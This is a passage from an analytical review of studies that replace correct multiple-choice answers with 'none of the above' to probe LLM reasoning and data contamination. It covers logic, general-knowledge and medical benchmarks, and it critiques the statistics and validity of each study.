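*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instead keeps the options and has a model minimally rewrite the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes the only correct one. This is like the change of context in the previous section that made C the answer to the keyboarding question. The method would fail on that question, because the option before the original answer, B, is A. A is equivalent to D, so no context could make A the only statement that must be true.

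### Putting the none option in place of a distractor

If accuracy falls after a none option replaces the correct answer, the phrase may have confused the model. A control condition tests this by replacing a distractor with the none option instead. In the keyboarding question, the none option could replace D, and B would still be correct.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on three versions of the questions: the original, one where "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, and one where it replaced a randomly chosen wrong answer. Accuracy fell much further when it replaced the correct answer.

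The control also shows whether a model always or never chooses the none option. A model that always chooses it scores 100% when that option is the key and 0% when it is a distractor. A model that never chooses it scores 0% when that option is the key and gains a little in the control, where choosing among three options instead of four raises its chance level from 25% to 33%. Tam and colleagues noticed this effect in one of their models.

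But the control doesn't make the two tasks equally hard, because a model has to rule out every other option only when the none option is correct. A large gap between the two conditions therefore shows that the phrase alone isn't responsible, but it doesn't show whether the model does worse because it no longer has the original answer to recognize, struggles to eliminate options or is reluctant to choose a none option.

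Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, combined the two conditions in a single benchmark. Their method deletes one option at random and adds "None of the above" as the last option. With four options, the deleted one is the correct answer a quarter of the time. They tested 18 open-weight models on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, using five random versions of each to average out the effect of which options were deleted. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

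That average is hard to compare with a replacement drop, because the correct answer stays in place in most questions. If all questions had four options and accuracy changed only where the correct answer was missing, an overall loss of 12.1 points would require a loss of about 48 points on those questions. Elhady and colleagues also left some questions unchanged, which makes the average drop even smaller.

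Their random replacement changed how some models ranked. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% on the original benchmarks, close to the 76.8% of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. On the altered benchmarks, Qwen scored 54.9% and Llama 67.0%. When models wrote out their reasoning on MMLU and related benchmarks, their scores fell by 1.4 to 14.6 points.

In the main experiments, each model first saw five solved examples, which Elhady and colleagues chose so that at least one would usually have the none option as its answer. If all five examples are eligible for replacement, the probability of this is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%, for four-option questions. With ten options, as in much of MMLU-Pro, it is only 1 − (9/10)⁵, or 41%, so many models would have seen no example in which the none option was correct.

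### When is the none option really correct?

In a strictly deductive question like the keyboarding one, every distractor is still wrong after the replacement, so the none option is correct.

If a question asks for the best option, that option is the key, and when it is deleted, the next-best option becomes the best one left. The none option is then correct only if there is also a minimum standard that this next-best option fails to meet.

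Suppose someone argues that new speed cameras reduced accidents on a road, and the question asks what would most weaken the argument. The correct answer is that a bypass opened the same year and halved the traffic. One distractor, that accidents also fell slightly on a nearby road without cameras, weakens the argument less. If "none of the above" replaces the correct answer, a careful reader has good reason to choose this distractor, but the test counts that as an error. The new question would still be valid if the remaining options were all irrelevant to the argument.

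The LSAT's instructions allow for such cases. LSAC, which runs the exam, warns in its *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions* that for some questions "more than one of the choices could conceivably answer the question", and asks candidates to choose the best. This affects much of ReClor. When the dataset was built, one wrong option per question was deleted at random, which would have removed a single defensible runner-up only a quarter of the time.

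Elhady and colleagues dealt with the problem by separating questions with a single correct answer from those with a single best answer, and leaving the best-answer questions unchanged. They had GPT-4o-mini label questions from four benchmarks, then trained a small classifier on the labels. When they checked it against 1,000 questions they had labelled by hand, it found 98.9% of the best-answer questions. It classified 20.3% of questions as best-answer in MMLU, 16.8% in MMLU-Pro and about 3% to 5% in three benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness and school science.

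They conclude that about 1% of their altered benchmark may be incoherent, which is too high if the classifier is as good as it seems. The classifier missed 1.1% of the best-answer questions, which would be about 0.2% of all questions in MMLU, and the random replacement would delete the correct answer in only some of those.

Tam and colleagues give four conditions for using a none option, with these examples:

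1. The question has one exact answer, as in "What is 2 + 2?"
2. It tests precise knowledge for which an approximation won't do, such as the chemical symbol for gold.
3. The answer is a verifiable fact, such as who was the first president of the United States.
4. The options are mutually exclusive and don't form a natural sequence.

Tam and colleagues give an example of a question that fails after replacement. It asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus. When the "none" option replaces the correct answer, a fetus, a model may choose an embryo, the stage just before. The "none" option could still be defended on a strict reading, since an embryo hasn't reached the stage described, but Tam and colleagues consider the new question ambiguous. They give the same warning about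 choosing a size of cannula, a tube inserted into a vein, from a numbered series, because the next size becomes the natural choice if the right one is missing.

Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply these conditions to MMLU. It judged 73% of questions in science and mathematics subjects suitable on average, but only about 50% in the social sciences. These labels should be treated with caution. GPT-4o was instructed to accept a question that met any of the criteria, so one with an exact answer could pass even if its options formed a sequence. On a sample of 200 questions, the model agreed with human labels 72.4% of the time. The reported Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the same comparison must be an error, because kappa corrects agreement for chance and can't be higher than the raw agreement.

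The conditions also don't fully apply to logic questions. Options A and D in the keyboarding question are equivalent, so they aren't mutually exclusive, but the none option is still valid because neither follows from the context. For a deductive question, it is enough to check that no remaining option follows.

Other studies have filtered less. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a script to look for options such as "none of the above" and "all of the above", which would conflict with the new correct answer. The script doesn't detect best-answer questions, which Elhady and colleagues estimate make up about a fifth of MMLU. Liu and colleagues write that none-option variants need human verification, but they replaced answers across their full raw collection, which includes LSAT and GMAT questions.

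Invalid questions can lower even a perfect reasoner's score. Let v be the share of replaced questions that have a defensible runner-up, and q the probability that the reasoner chooses it over the none option. The expected score is:

score = 1 − v × q

If a third of the questions are invalid and the reasoner always chooses the runner-up on those, it scores 67%, a replacement drop of 33 points, although it recognised nothing and made no mistakes. If it chooses the runner-up on half of them, it scores 83%. A model that always picks the none option without reading the questions scores 100%.

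A third is realistic for some material, since clinicians who checked 100 medical questions for one such test kept only 68. It fits less well with Liu and colleagues' results, in which no model lost more than 2.5 points. Either few of their questions had a strong second-best answer, or the models usually chose the "none" option anyway.

Altering the correct answer so that the model should reject every option can also make the second-best option correct. In a best-answer question, a new correct answer must be better than every distractor. Rewording the correct answer avoids these problems if the meaning stays the same.

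### Measuring the drop

The same results can look quite different depending on whether the drop in accuracy is absolute or relative. In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' tests on the English version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% accuracy, and Llama-2-7B fell from 40% to 29%. The drop was 24 percentage points for o3-mini and only 11 for Llama-2-7B, but the relative drops were almost identical, at 27.0% and 27.5%.

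Neither figure takes account of guessing. With four options, Llama-2-7B fell from 15 points above chance to 4, losing nearly three-quarters of its advantage over random guessing. o3-mini fell from 64 points above chance to 40, losing three-eighths, which makes it look more robust than Llama-2-7B. A weakness of this measure is that the loss can exceed 100%, because a model that avoids none options can score well below chance on the replaced questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also report chance-corrected scores, but calculate percentage drops only from ordinary accuracy. Reporting both accuracies is safest because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

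A comparison should also track individual questions. The model answers each question before and after the replacement, so each falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, or wrong then right. If, out of n questions, L go from right to wrong and G go from wrong to right, the replacement drop is (L − G)/n.

Suppose a model's accuracy on 200 questions falls by 5 points, a net loss of 10 correct answers. It might have lost 12 and gained 2, or lost 20 and gained 10. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, calculates the probability of an imbalance at least this large if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. In the test's exact form, that probability is about 1% in the first case, which is fairly strong evidence of a real change, and about 10% in the second, which is weak evidence.

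A model's answers can change between runs of the same question. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same 9,161 multiple-choice questions about farm images, with different random seeds. Between two runs, 380 to 1,018 of each model's correct answers became wrong, and 371 to 975 of its wrong answers became correct. These changes largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. Researchers therefore also need repeated runs of the original questions to identify which ones a model stopped answering correctly because of a replacement.

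### How the share of none answers affects the ranking

When the none option is the key in only some of the questions, overall accuracy combines two different scores. None recall is the share of those questions in which the model correctly chooses the none option. Listed accuracy is its accuracy on the other questions, where the correct answer is in the list. If r is the share of questions whose key is the none option, then:

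accuracy = r × none recall + (1 − r) × listed accuracy

Ranario and colleagues use this identity to show how a test designer's choice of r can change which model comes out ahead. In one of their tests, Muse-Glimmer-30B had a none recall of 62.4% and a listed accuracy of 43.3%. Qwen3.6-35B had 42.3% and 49.1%. If neither model changes any of its behaviour, the identity gives these overall accuracies:

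| Share of questions with the none option as key (r) | Muse-Glimmer-30B (%) | Qwen3.6-35B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| 30% | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| 50% | 52.9 | 45.7 |

For r = 10%, Muse-Glimmer's score is 0.10 × 62.4 + 0.90 × 43.3 = 45.2. Muse-Glimmer scores higher than Qwen only when r is above about 22%. Ranario and colleagues then tested seven models with r set to 10% and 50%. The changes in accuracy were within 1.4 points of those calculated from the two separate scores, so the models were answering much as before.

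A full replacement like Bao and colleagues' removes the correct answer from every question (r = 100%), so accuracy on the replaced questions is none recall. The control keeps every correct answer and includes the none option as a distractor (r = 0%), so it measures listed accuracy. Reporting the two separately would show whether a model detects when the answer is missing or tends to choose the none option regardless.

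In WiCkeD, r is at most about 25% for four-option questions and 10% for ten-option ones, so a model that never chooses the none option loses less accuracy on the ten-option questions. In one run of Elhady and colleagues' experiments, models lost an average of 11.7 points on MMLU and 6.2 on MMLU-Pro. The models also had less accuracy to lose on MMLU-Pro, where they started at 50.5% instead of 71.9%, but part of the gap may be because the none option was correct less often there.

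## What happened when the correct answers in logical reasoning questions were replaced?

Bao and colleagues first posted their study in October 2023. When they replaced the correct answers in ReClor, GPT-4's score fell by 73 percentage points. They concluded that language models do not reason robustly about logic. They found the same drop when they repeated the test, but GPT-4 scored well below random guessing, which a lack of reasoning ability can't explain. Some of the other models' scores dropped because of how those models are built.

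### The altered questions

Bao and colleagues altered three datasets to make ReClor-plus, LogiQA-plus and LogiQAv2-plus. LogiQAv2 is an updated version of LogiQA. Each altered dataset has a shuffled, a replaced and a combined set. They used the original validation questions because the test questions are private and serve to rank models on a public leaderboard. ReClor has 500 validation questions and LogiQAv2 has 1,569, according to *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (2024).

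Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra instructions with the altered questions. For the shuffled set, they added an example question with shuffled options. For the replaced set, they added a sentence, which their paper gives in two forms. One invites the model to respond that there is no correct answer, and the other is "You can select the option that none of the other options is correct". The second is clearer because it states that such an option exists and that the model may choose it. For the combined set, they added both the example and the sentence.

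It is unclear which form the models saw. Bao and colleagues print six worked examples from the combined sets, and those prompts contain neither sentence.

### The drop on ReClor

The tests covered models that generate text (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller open models Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA) and classifiers trained specifically to choose between options (MERIt and AMR-LDA). The table shows their accuracy on ReClor. MERIt and AMR-LDA had been trained on the ordinary training questions of all three datasets, and Alpaca-7B on those of ReClor.

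| Model | Original (%) | Replaced (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 14.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 19.2 | 37.8 |
| MERIt and AMR-LDA | about 97 | 24 to 29 | about 68 to 73 |
| Alpaca-7B | 16.8 | 23.6 | −6.8 |

Shuffling had little effect on GPT-4, which still scored 84.1%. With both changes it scored 13.1%, about the same as with replacement alone, so replacement caused almost all of the drop.

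These results are good evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the answer letters, which stay the same in the replaced set. GPT-4 may have memorised the answers' wording, or its reasoning may depend on having the right answer in the list.

Alpaca-7B's accuracy on ReClor rose from 16.8% to 52.8% when the options were shuffled, and on LogiQAv2 it did better on the replaced questions (36.6%) than on the originals (19.1%). Reasoning doesn't explain why shuffling the options would triple a score. The model was probably reacting to the options' positions or to details of the format. Because its accuracy on the original questions was below chance, its replacement drop is meaningless.

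Bao and colleagues later repeated the ReClor test with a newer version of GPT-4 at three settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Accuracy was 88.2% to 88.8% on the original questions, 17.2% to 18.4% on those with replaced answers and 14.4% to 14.8% on the combined set. The original result therefore held in a newer version and across temperature settings. Later models, such as those that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026, behave very differently.

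### Written reasoning and larger models

A model that answers immediately has little opportunity to rule out three options. Bao and colleagues therefore also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, on the combined sets. Each cell shows accuracy without written reasoning, then with it.

| Model | ReClor (%) | LogiQA (%) | LogiQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
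| Alpaca-7B | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.3 → 3.4 | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.4 → 13.2 | 18.0 → 16.7 | 17.8 → 15.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.5 → 10.9 | 22.9 → 16.7 | 25.8 → 17.2 |
| GPT-4 | 13.1 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 25.2 | 16.9 → 21.8 |

Writing out the reasoning helped GPT-4 on all three datasets, by 5 to 9 points, and hurt GPT-3.5 on all three. Bao and colleagues note that even GPT-4's improved accuracy is no different from random guessing. That is about right for LogiQA, but on ReClor and LogiQAv2 it is still below chance. (Elsewhere in the paper, the LogiQA figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without written reasoning are 25.8% and 16.9%, identical to the LogiQAv2 figures. This looks like a copying error.)

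Bao and colleagues also tested whether model size matters by running LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters on the combined sets, without further training. On ReClor, the models scored 12.6%, 6.6%, 3.6% and 7.2%, respectively. On LogiQA, scores rose slightly, from 11.7% for the smallest model to 14.0% for the largest, and on LogiQAv2 they stayed between 10.1% and 11.7%. Bao and colleagues conclude that larger models in the same family don't necessarily reason more robustly, but they warn that this may not apply to other families.

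Even that conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model that named a random letter every time would score 25%, so scores of 4% or 12% suggest that the LLaMA models often gave no usable letter. These versions had not been trained to follow instructions. If most of a model's errors come from not answering in the required form, the test can't show whether a larger model reasons better.

They concluded that neither chain-of-thought prompting nor model size alone is enough for robust reasoning, though training on altered questions or adding logically equivalent statements to the prompt raised some scores.

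### Worse than guessing

Random guessing on 500 four-option questions gives 125 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 9.7. GPT-4's 14.5% is about 73 correct answers, more than five standard deviations below that average. A random guesser would do this badly less than once in ten million attempts. GPT-3.5's 19.2% is 96 correct answers, three standard deviations below. (Some of the GPT scores don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 500, so Bao and colleagues may have left out a few questions, but that hardly affects the calculation.)

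A model that had no idea which option was correct and chose blindly would therefore have beaten GPT-4. To score this low, GPT-4 must have systematically chosen something other than the none option. Let s be the share of questions on which it works out that every distractor is wrong and chooses the none option, and let p be the probability that it chooses the none option on the rest. Then:

score = s + (1 − s) × p

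If p were 25%, as in blind guessing, the score would be at least 25%, even if s were zero. The score was 14.5%, so p can be at most 14.5%. So when GPT-4 hadn't ruled out the distractors, it chose the none option at most about one time in seven.

There are two obvious explanations. GPT-4 may have been drawn to the distractors, since a model that follows the passage fairly well may pick a plausible wrong option more often than a blind guesser would. Or it may have avoided the "none" option itself.

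A third possibility is that some answers were unusable because GPT-4 said there was no correct answer but didn't name a letter, which the added instruction seemed to allow. This would make its score too low, but how often it happened is unknown.

Whichever explanation is right, a lower score on the replaced questions doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the original questions and worse on the replaced ones. If the replaced score measured reasoning ability, GPT-4 would be worse at reasoning than GPT-3.5, and both would be worse than a random guesser. More plausibly, GPT-4 made more consistent choices, and the replacement turned those choices into errors.

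Accuracy alone can't show whether GPT-4 was attracted to the distractors or avoided the none option. Counting which distractors it chose would help. If its errors clustered on the distractor that people also find most tempting, attraction would be the better explanation.

### Six errors in detail

GPT-4 chose a distractor in all six worked examples when it answered directly, and chain-of-thought prompting corrected three of those answers. Bao and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of error was.

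One example is a plain failure of deduction. A laboratory has three types of robot. Type A recognises colours, type B recognises shapes and type C recognises neither. When told to pick up red balls, robot 1 picks up red squares and robot 2 picks up a basketball. The task is to identify what must be true, and the remaining options are that neither robot is type C, that both are type C, and that robot 1 is type A and robot 2 is type B.

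None of these follows. Robot 1 can't be type B, because a robot that recognised shapes wouldn't have picked up squares. Robot 2 can't be type A, assuming the basketball isn't red. But either could be a type C robot that happened to pick up something with one of the right features. GPT-4's written reasoning treated the red squares as proof that robot 1 recognises red, and the basketball as proof that robot 2 recognises shapes. It then declared two of the three options true and chose one of them, although only one answer could be correct.

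Another example suggests a problem with the question more than with the model. An advertisement claims that the dental profession knows a toothpaste is the best way to fight cavities, because five dentists agreed that its formula is the most effective. The question asks which argument has the most similar flaw. One remaining option claims that electing a candidate would be best for the nation, because ten voters agreed that electing him would help it. GPT-4 chose this option both with and without written reasoning, on the grounds that it also draws a broad conclusion from a small sample. Bao and colleagues scored this as an error, but the option is a reasonable choice for "most similar" once the original answer, presumably a closer match, has been removed.

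In a third example, GPT-4 misread the none option. The passage is about older people in China who move to cities to look after their grandchildren, and the question asks what best supports the prediction that their number will grow. GPT-4 assessed each option in turn and dismissed the none option as "not relevant to the claim". It treated a statement about the other options as more evidence about older people. A model that does this will almost never choose the none option, however well it understands the passage.

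A model can also give a muddled explanation for a correct answer. One question defines directed thinking and asks which example does not fit the definition. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 found that all three examples fit, which makes the none option correct. GPT-4 chose that option, but said it did so because the option "contradicts the analysis" of the others, when the analysis supports it.

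### Models that score one option at a time

The drop for MERIt and AMR-LDA has a different explanation, based on their design rather than on an experiment by Bao and colleagues. Both add a classification layer to DeBERTa, a language model built for analysing text. MERIt had extra training on examples built from relations between things mentioned in Wikipedia. AMR-LDA learned from pairs of sentences that were either logically equivalent or only looked equivalent.

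Both models score each option separately:

score of option i = f(context, question, option i)

These classifiers choose the option with the highest score, so shuffling the options can't change their answers. A classifier that had memorised every correct sentence would be just as stable, and so would one that always chose the longest option. Bao and colleagues nevertheless treat this stability as a sign that the models rely on more than memorisation.

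The same design prevents the models from working out whether a none option is true. "None of the other options is correct" is a claim about the other options, which the model doesn't have when it scores that sentence. Suppose the none option replaces the correct answer, B, in one version of the keyboarding question and the distractor D in another. It is correct in the first version and wrong in the second, but the model receives the same input for it both times: the two statements about keyboarding skills, the question and the words of the none option. The model must therefore give the none option the same score, t, in both versions.

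The model could still get both versions right, but only if t happened to be in the right place:

f(A), f(C) and f(D) < t < f(B)

In other words, the none option would have to work as a pass mark, with every wrong option below it and every correct option above it. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to set such a mark. A classifier that chooses among four options typically converts its scores s₁ to s₄ into probabilities like this:

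P(option i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

Adding the same number to all four options' scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore teaches the model to score the correct option above the others in the same question, but not what score a correct option should have, so a wrong option in one question may score higher than a correct option in another. A model could learn a minimum score for correct options if its training included many none-of-the-above options, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, but ordinary training questions aren't designed to teach this.

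If the none option's score were unrelated to the scores of the three distractors, it would be the highest about a quarter of the time. MERIt and AMR-LDA got 24% to 29% of the replaced questions right, which is close to that. Their drop of about 70 points is almost as large as GPT-4's, but it would be expected even if they had reasoned perfectly on the original questions, so it provides no evidence of shortcuts.

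Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the format of these benchmarks may give classifiers an unfair advantage over models that generate text. On the replaced questions, the format puts the classifiers at a disadvantage because they don't receive all the options at once. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do, so this doesn't explain their results.

### Do models know why the wrong options are wrong?

To reach a none option by reasoning, a model has to reject every distractor. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, tested whether models could explain such rejections on ReClor, without taking the correct answers away. They built sub-questions in four steps:

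1. Fifty crowdworkers wrote a one-sentence reason why each option in 1,200 questions was right or wrong.
2. Other workers tried to match each reason to its option. They succeeded for 3,828 of the 4,800 reasons.
3. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, wrote sub-questions asking why a particular option was right or wrong. The four reasons served as the answer options. If one had failed the matching test, "None of the above choices" took its place.
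4. Three people answered each sub-question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least two of them got it right. If all three chose the none option, that became the correct answer.

This left 3,003 sub-questions about 943 ReClor questions. Of these, 785 ask why the correct option is right (selective) and 2,218 ask why a distractor is wrong (eliminative). The first two models in the table were given five solved ReClor questions beforehand, and Flan-UL2 was given none.

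| Test-taker | ReClor questions (%) | Selective sub-questions (%) | Eliminative sub-questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 |
| InstructGPT | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 56.2 | 84.5 | 59.1 |
| People | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 |

People also scored lower on the eliminative sub-questions, but the gap was 14 points, compared with 41 for LLaMA 2 70B. InstructGPT answered a ReClor question and all of its sub-questions correctly in 18.2% of cases, LLaMA 2 70B in 17.7%, and people in 52.9%. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered InstructGPT's scores.

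The eliminative sub-questions contain awkward negations. For example, if a distractor is that an argument confuses probability with certainty, the sub-question is what evidence there is that the argument does not make this mistake. To check whether the wording was the problem, Kawabata and Sugawara removed the sub-questions and asked InstructGPT to pick the reason an option was right or wrong. It picked the correct reason for 89.7% of correct options but only 31.5% of wrong ones, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

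They take this as evidence of a serious weakness in understanding why options are wrong. It could partly be that the models are again favoring the correct answer. The reason supporting the correct answer is always among the four choices, so a model that kept choosing it would do very well on correct options and very badly on wrong ones.

The sub-questions also depend less on the passage than they should. When Kawabata and Sugawara removed the passage and gave InstructGPT five solved sub-questions as examples, its accuracy on the sub-questions didn't change, and even rose slightly on the eliminative ones, from 63.0% to 64.7%. Its accuracy on the ReClor questions themselves fell by almost 30 points. The model could apparently match the wording of a sub-question to the wording of a reason, so its eliminative score shows little about whether it can use the passage to reject a distractor.

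Kawabata and Sugawara provide better evidence in a different experiment, in which they added the human-written reasons to the original ReClor questions. InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 91.4% when the questions included the reason the correct option was right, but fell to 66.0% when they included the reasons the distractors were wrong. The reasons against the distractors should have made the questions easier, since a solver who accepts them can find the answer by elimination. InstructGPT seems to have been unable to use them.

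A model could fail many replaced questions without having used a shortcut on the originals. It might derive the correct answer from the context and recognise it in the list, but still be poor at eliminating wrong options. The argument behind answer replacement assumes instead that a model able to reason its way to the correct answer will also reject the distractors.

### Does an example help?

A none option appears in 1,102 of the sub-questions and is the correct answer in 222 of them. Kawabata and Sugawara tested InstructGPT on these after showing it five solved sub-questions. It got 62.7% of the 1,102 right but only 32.0% of the 222. These figures imply that it got about 70% right when the none option was a distractor, so the option's presence in the list was not enough to confuse the model.

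InstructGPT seemed to do much better when one of the five examples had "none" as its correct answer. With such an example, it chose "none" on 40.9% of the questions where that was correct, compared with 13.7% without one. "None" counted as correct only if all three human checkers chose it, so these errors are less likely than those on automatically replaced questions to be due to another defensible option.

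The two percentages come from different questions, however, because Kawabata and Sugawara divided the sub-questions into five batches and used different examples for each. In the two batches with an example whose correct answer was "none", InstructGPT scored 43.8% and 40.6% on the "none" items. In the three batches without one, it scored 10.3%, 25.9% and 0%. The published percentages are consistent with 61 correct answers out of 149 with such an example and 10 out of 73 without, and with one batch supplying 133 of the 149. Some of the difference could come from that batch having easier questions.

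Still, the gap is large, and accuracy was again below chance without a solved example whose answer was "none". A single example can't teach a model much about logic, but it can show that "none" is sometimes correct. Bao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the replaced questions without such an example, so its low score may be partly because nothing showed it that "none" could be correct.

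## Does the same drop appear in general knowledge and medical questions?

Models also lose accuracy on school, university and medical exam questions when a "none of the above" option replaces the correct answer, and models from 2026 still do so on medical questions. These results are harder to interpret than the ones for logic, because a model can answer many of the questions from memory.

A model that has never seen the keyboarding question can derive the answer from its two statements, but anyone asked for the chemical symbol for gold has to remember it. A model may have learned from thousands of web pages that the symbol is Au, or it may have memorised one exam question along with its answer key. Its answer is the same either way, so contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge.

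Replacing the correct answer doesn't fully separate memorizing a test question from knowing the fact, because a model that has learned that the symbol for gold is Au can detect that Au is missing from the options, whether it learned the symbol from that question or elsewhere.

### General knowledge in English and Spanish

Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from the public MMLU benchmark and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, their private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. Human translators produced a Spanish version of MMLU and an English version of UNED-Access. The researchers prompted the models to give only the letter of the correct answer.

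On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on the English MMLU (about 35 percentage points) and 50% on the English UNED-Access (about 32 points). Individual relative drops ranged from 10% to 93%. Several models ended up well below chance, as GPT-4 did on ReClor. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, fell from 66% to 9% on the English MMLU.

The most accurate model was o3-mini, but DeepSeek-R1-70B was more robust. On the English MMLU, o3-mini lost 27% of its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 17%. On the English UNED-Access, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest drop of all, from 60% to 54%, although o3-mini still got 77% of the replaced questions right.

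Sánchez Salido and colleagues take DeepSeek's small drop as a sign of stronger reasoning, but the model's results by subject cast doubt on this. In elementary mathematics, its chance-corrected score (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.21 to 0.64 when the researchers removed the correct answers. Removing the answers can't have improved its arithmetic, so something probably lowered its original score, perhaps the requirement to answer with only a letter or the way the researchers extracted letters from its output. If the original score was too low, the measured drop is smaller than the real one.

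The subject results for the other models are more informative. This table shows kappa before and after replacement, in English.

| Exam and subject | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, elementary mathematics | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.68 → 0.22 |
| UNED-Access, mathematics | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.40 |
| UNED-Access, biology | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| UNED-Access, economics | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.92 → 0.68 |
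| UNED-Access, psychology | 0.85 → 0.26 | 0.86 → 0.68 |
| UNED-Access, literature | 0.65 → 0.05 | 0.82 → 0.12 |

In mathematics, o3-mini's accuracy barely dropped. It is a reasoning model, so it can work out the answer before it replies and choose the none option when that answer isn't listed. GPT-4o had to reply with a letter straight away, so it couldn't work out the answer first.

On literature questions, which usually require no calculation, both models' scores fell almost to the level of guessing. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the questions came from an unpublished English translation of a private exam. A more natural explanation is that the models knew enough to prefer the right answer when they saw it, but not enough to be sure the others were wrong.

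Nearly all the psychology questions already had "none of the other answers" as their fourth option, usually as a wrong answer, and o3-mini scored 0.85 on them. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed that option before replacing the correct answer with the same phrase, and o3-mini's score fell to 0.26. The phrase alone therefore can't explain the drop.

### Do the drops point to contamination?

If memorisation caused the drops, the drops should be larger on public questions than on private ones. They should also be larger in the original language than in translation, assuming that models have seen the originals more often. The abstract of the 2025 preprint reports both patterns and calls them signs of contamination, but the preprint's averages support only the larger drop on public questions.

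| Question set | Relative drop, original language (%) | Relative drop, translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (public) | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| UNED-Access (private) | 49.8 | 50.2 |

In both sets, the average drop was slightly larger in the translation, contrary to the abstract, but the differences are too small to mean much.

The preprint also reports that every model scored higher on the original MMLU questions in English than in Spanish. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could the fact that most models are better at English. On UNED-Access, whose questions were originally written in Spanish, only half of the models did better in Spanish.

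The gap of about seven points between the public and private sets is larger and goes in the predicted direction, but it shrinks to about three percentage points when measured as an absolute drop. Besides one being public and the other private, the two exams cover different subjects, and the table for o3-mini shows how much the subject matters. They also seem to differ in the number of options. Some kappa scores on UNED-Access are as low as −0.5, which is the minimum with three options. With four options, the minimum would be −0.33. When there are fewer options, a model is more likely to pick the none option by chance and has fewer distractors to reject.

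The later journal version is more cautious. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) summarise it in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, where they describe the differences between languages as minimal and interpret them as a sign that models generalise well across languages. They also note that models scored slightly higher on the private questions before replacement, which suggests that difficulty matters more than exposure. They still see "partial contamination effects" in the larger drop on public questions.

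This fits the numbers better, but similar scores in two languages don't rule out contamination either, because a model that has memorised the content of an English question may recognise it in Spanish. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), which uses Arabic texts, finds that translation can hide the effects of contamination from English-only tests. It proposes comparing a model's answers across languages and with the options reordered. Agreement between languages generally rose with contamination, though by different amounts in different models, and the paper treats such agreement as consistent with contamination but not proof of it.

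A better comparison would match public and private questions on subject, difficulty and number of options. Without that matching, the seven-point gap is only weak evidence that memorised questions contribute to the drop. It also leaves most of the drop unexplained, because models lost half their accuracy even on questions they had probably never seen.

### Sixty-eight medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues applied the test to medicine. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that option was correct and approved 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of those 68 in March and April 2025, with chain-of-thought prompting.

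| Model | Original, correct of 68 | Replaced, correct of 68 | Drop in points (95% interval) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 8.8 (2.7 to 18.9) | 9.5 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 16.2 (10.8 to 29.7) | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 26.5 (17.6 to 39.2) | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 33.8 (24.3 to 47.3) | 36.5 |
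| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 36.8 (28.4 to 51.4) | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 38.2 (27.0 to 51.4) | 47.3 |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The figures that Bedi and colleagues call "relative accuracy drops" are in percentage points.

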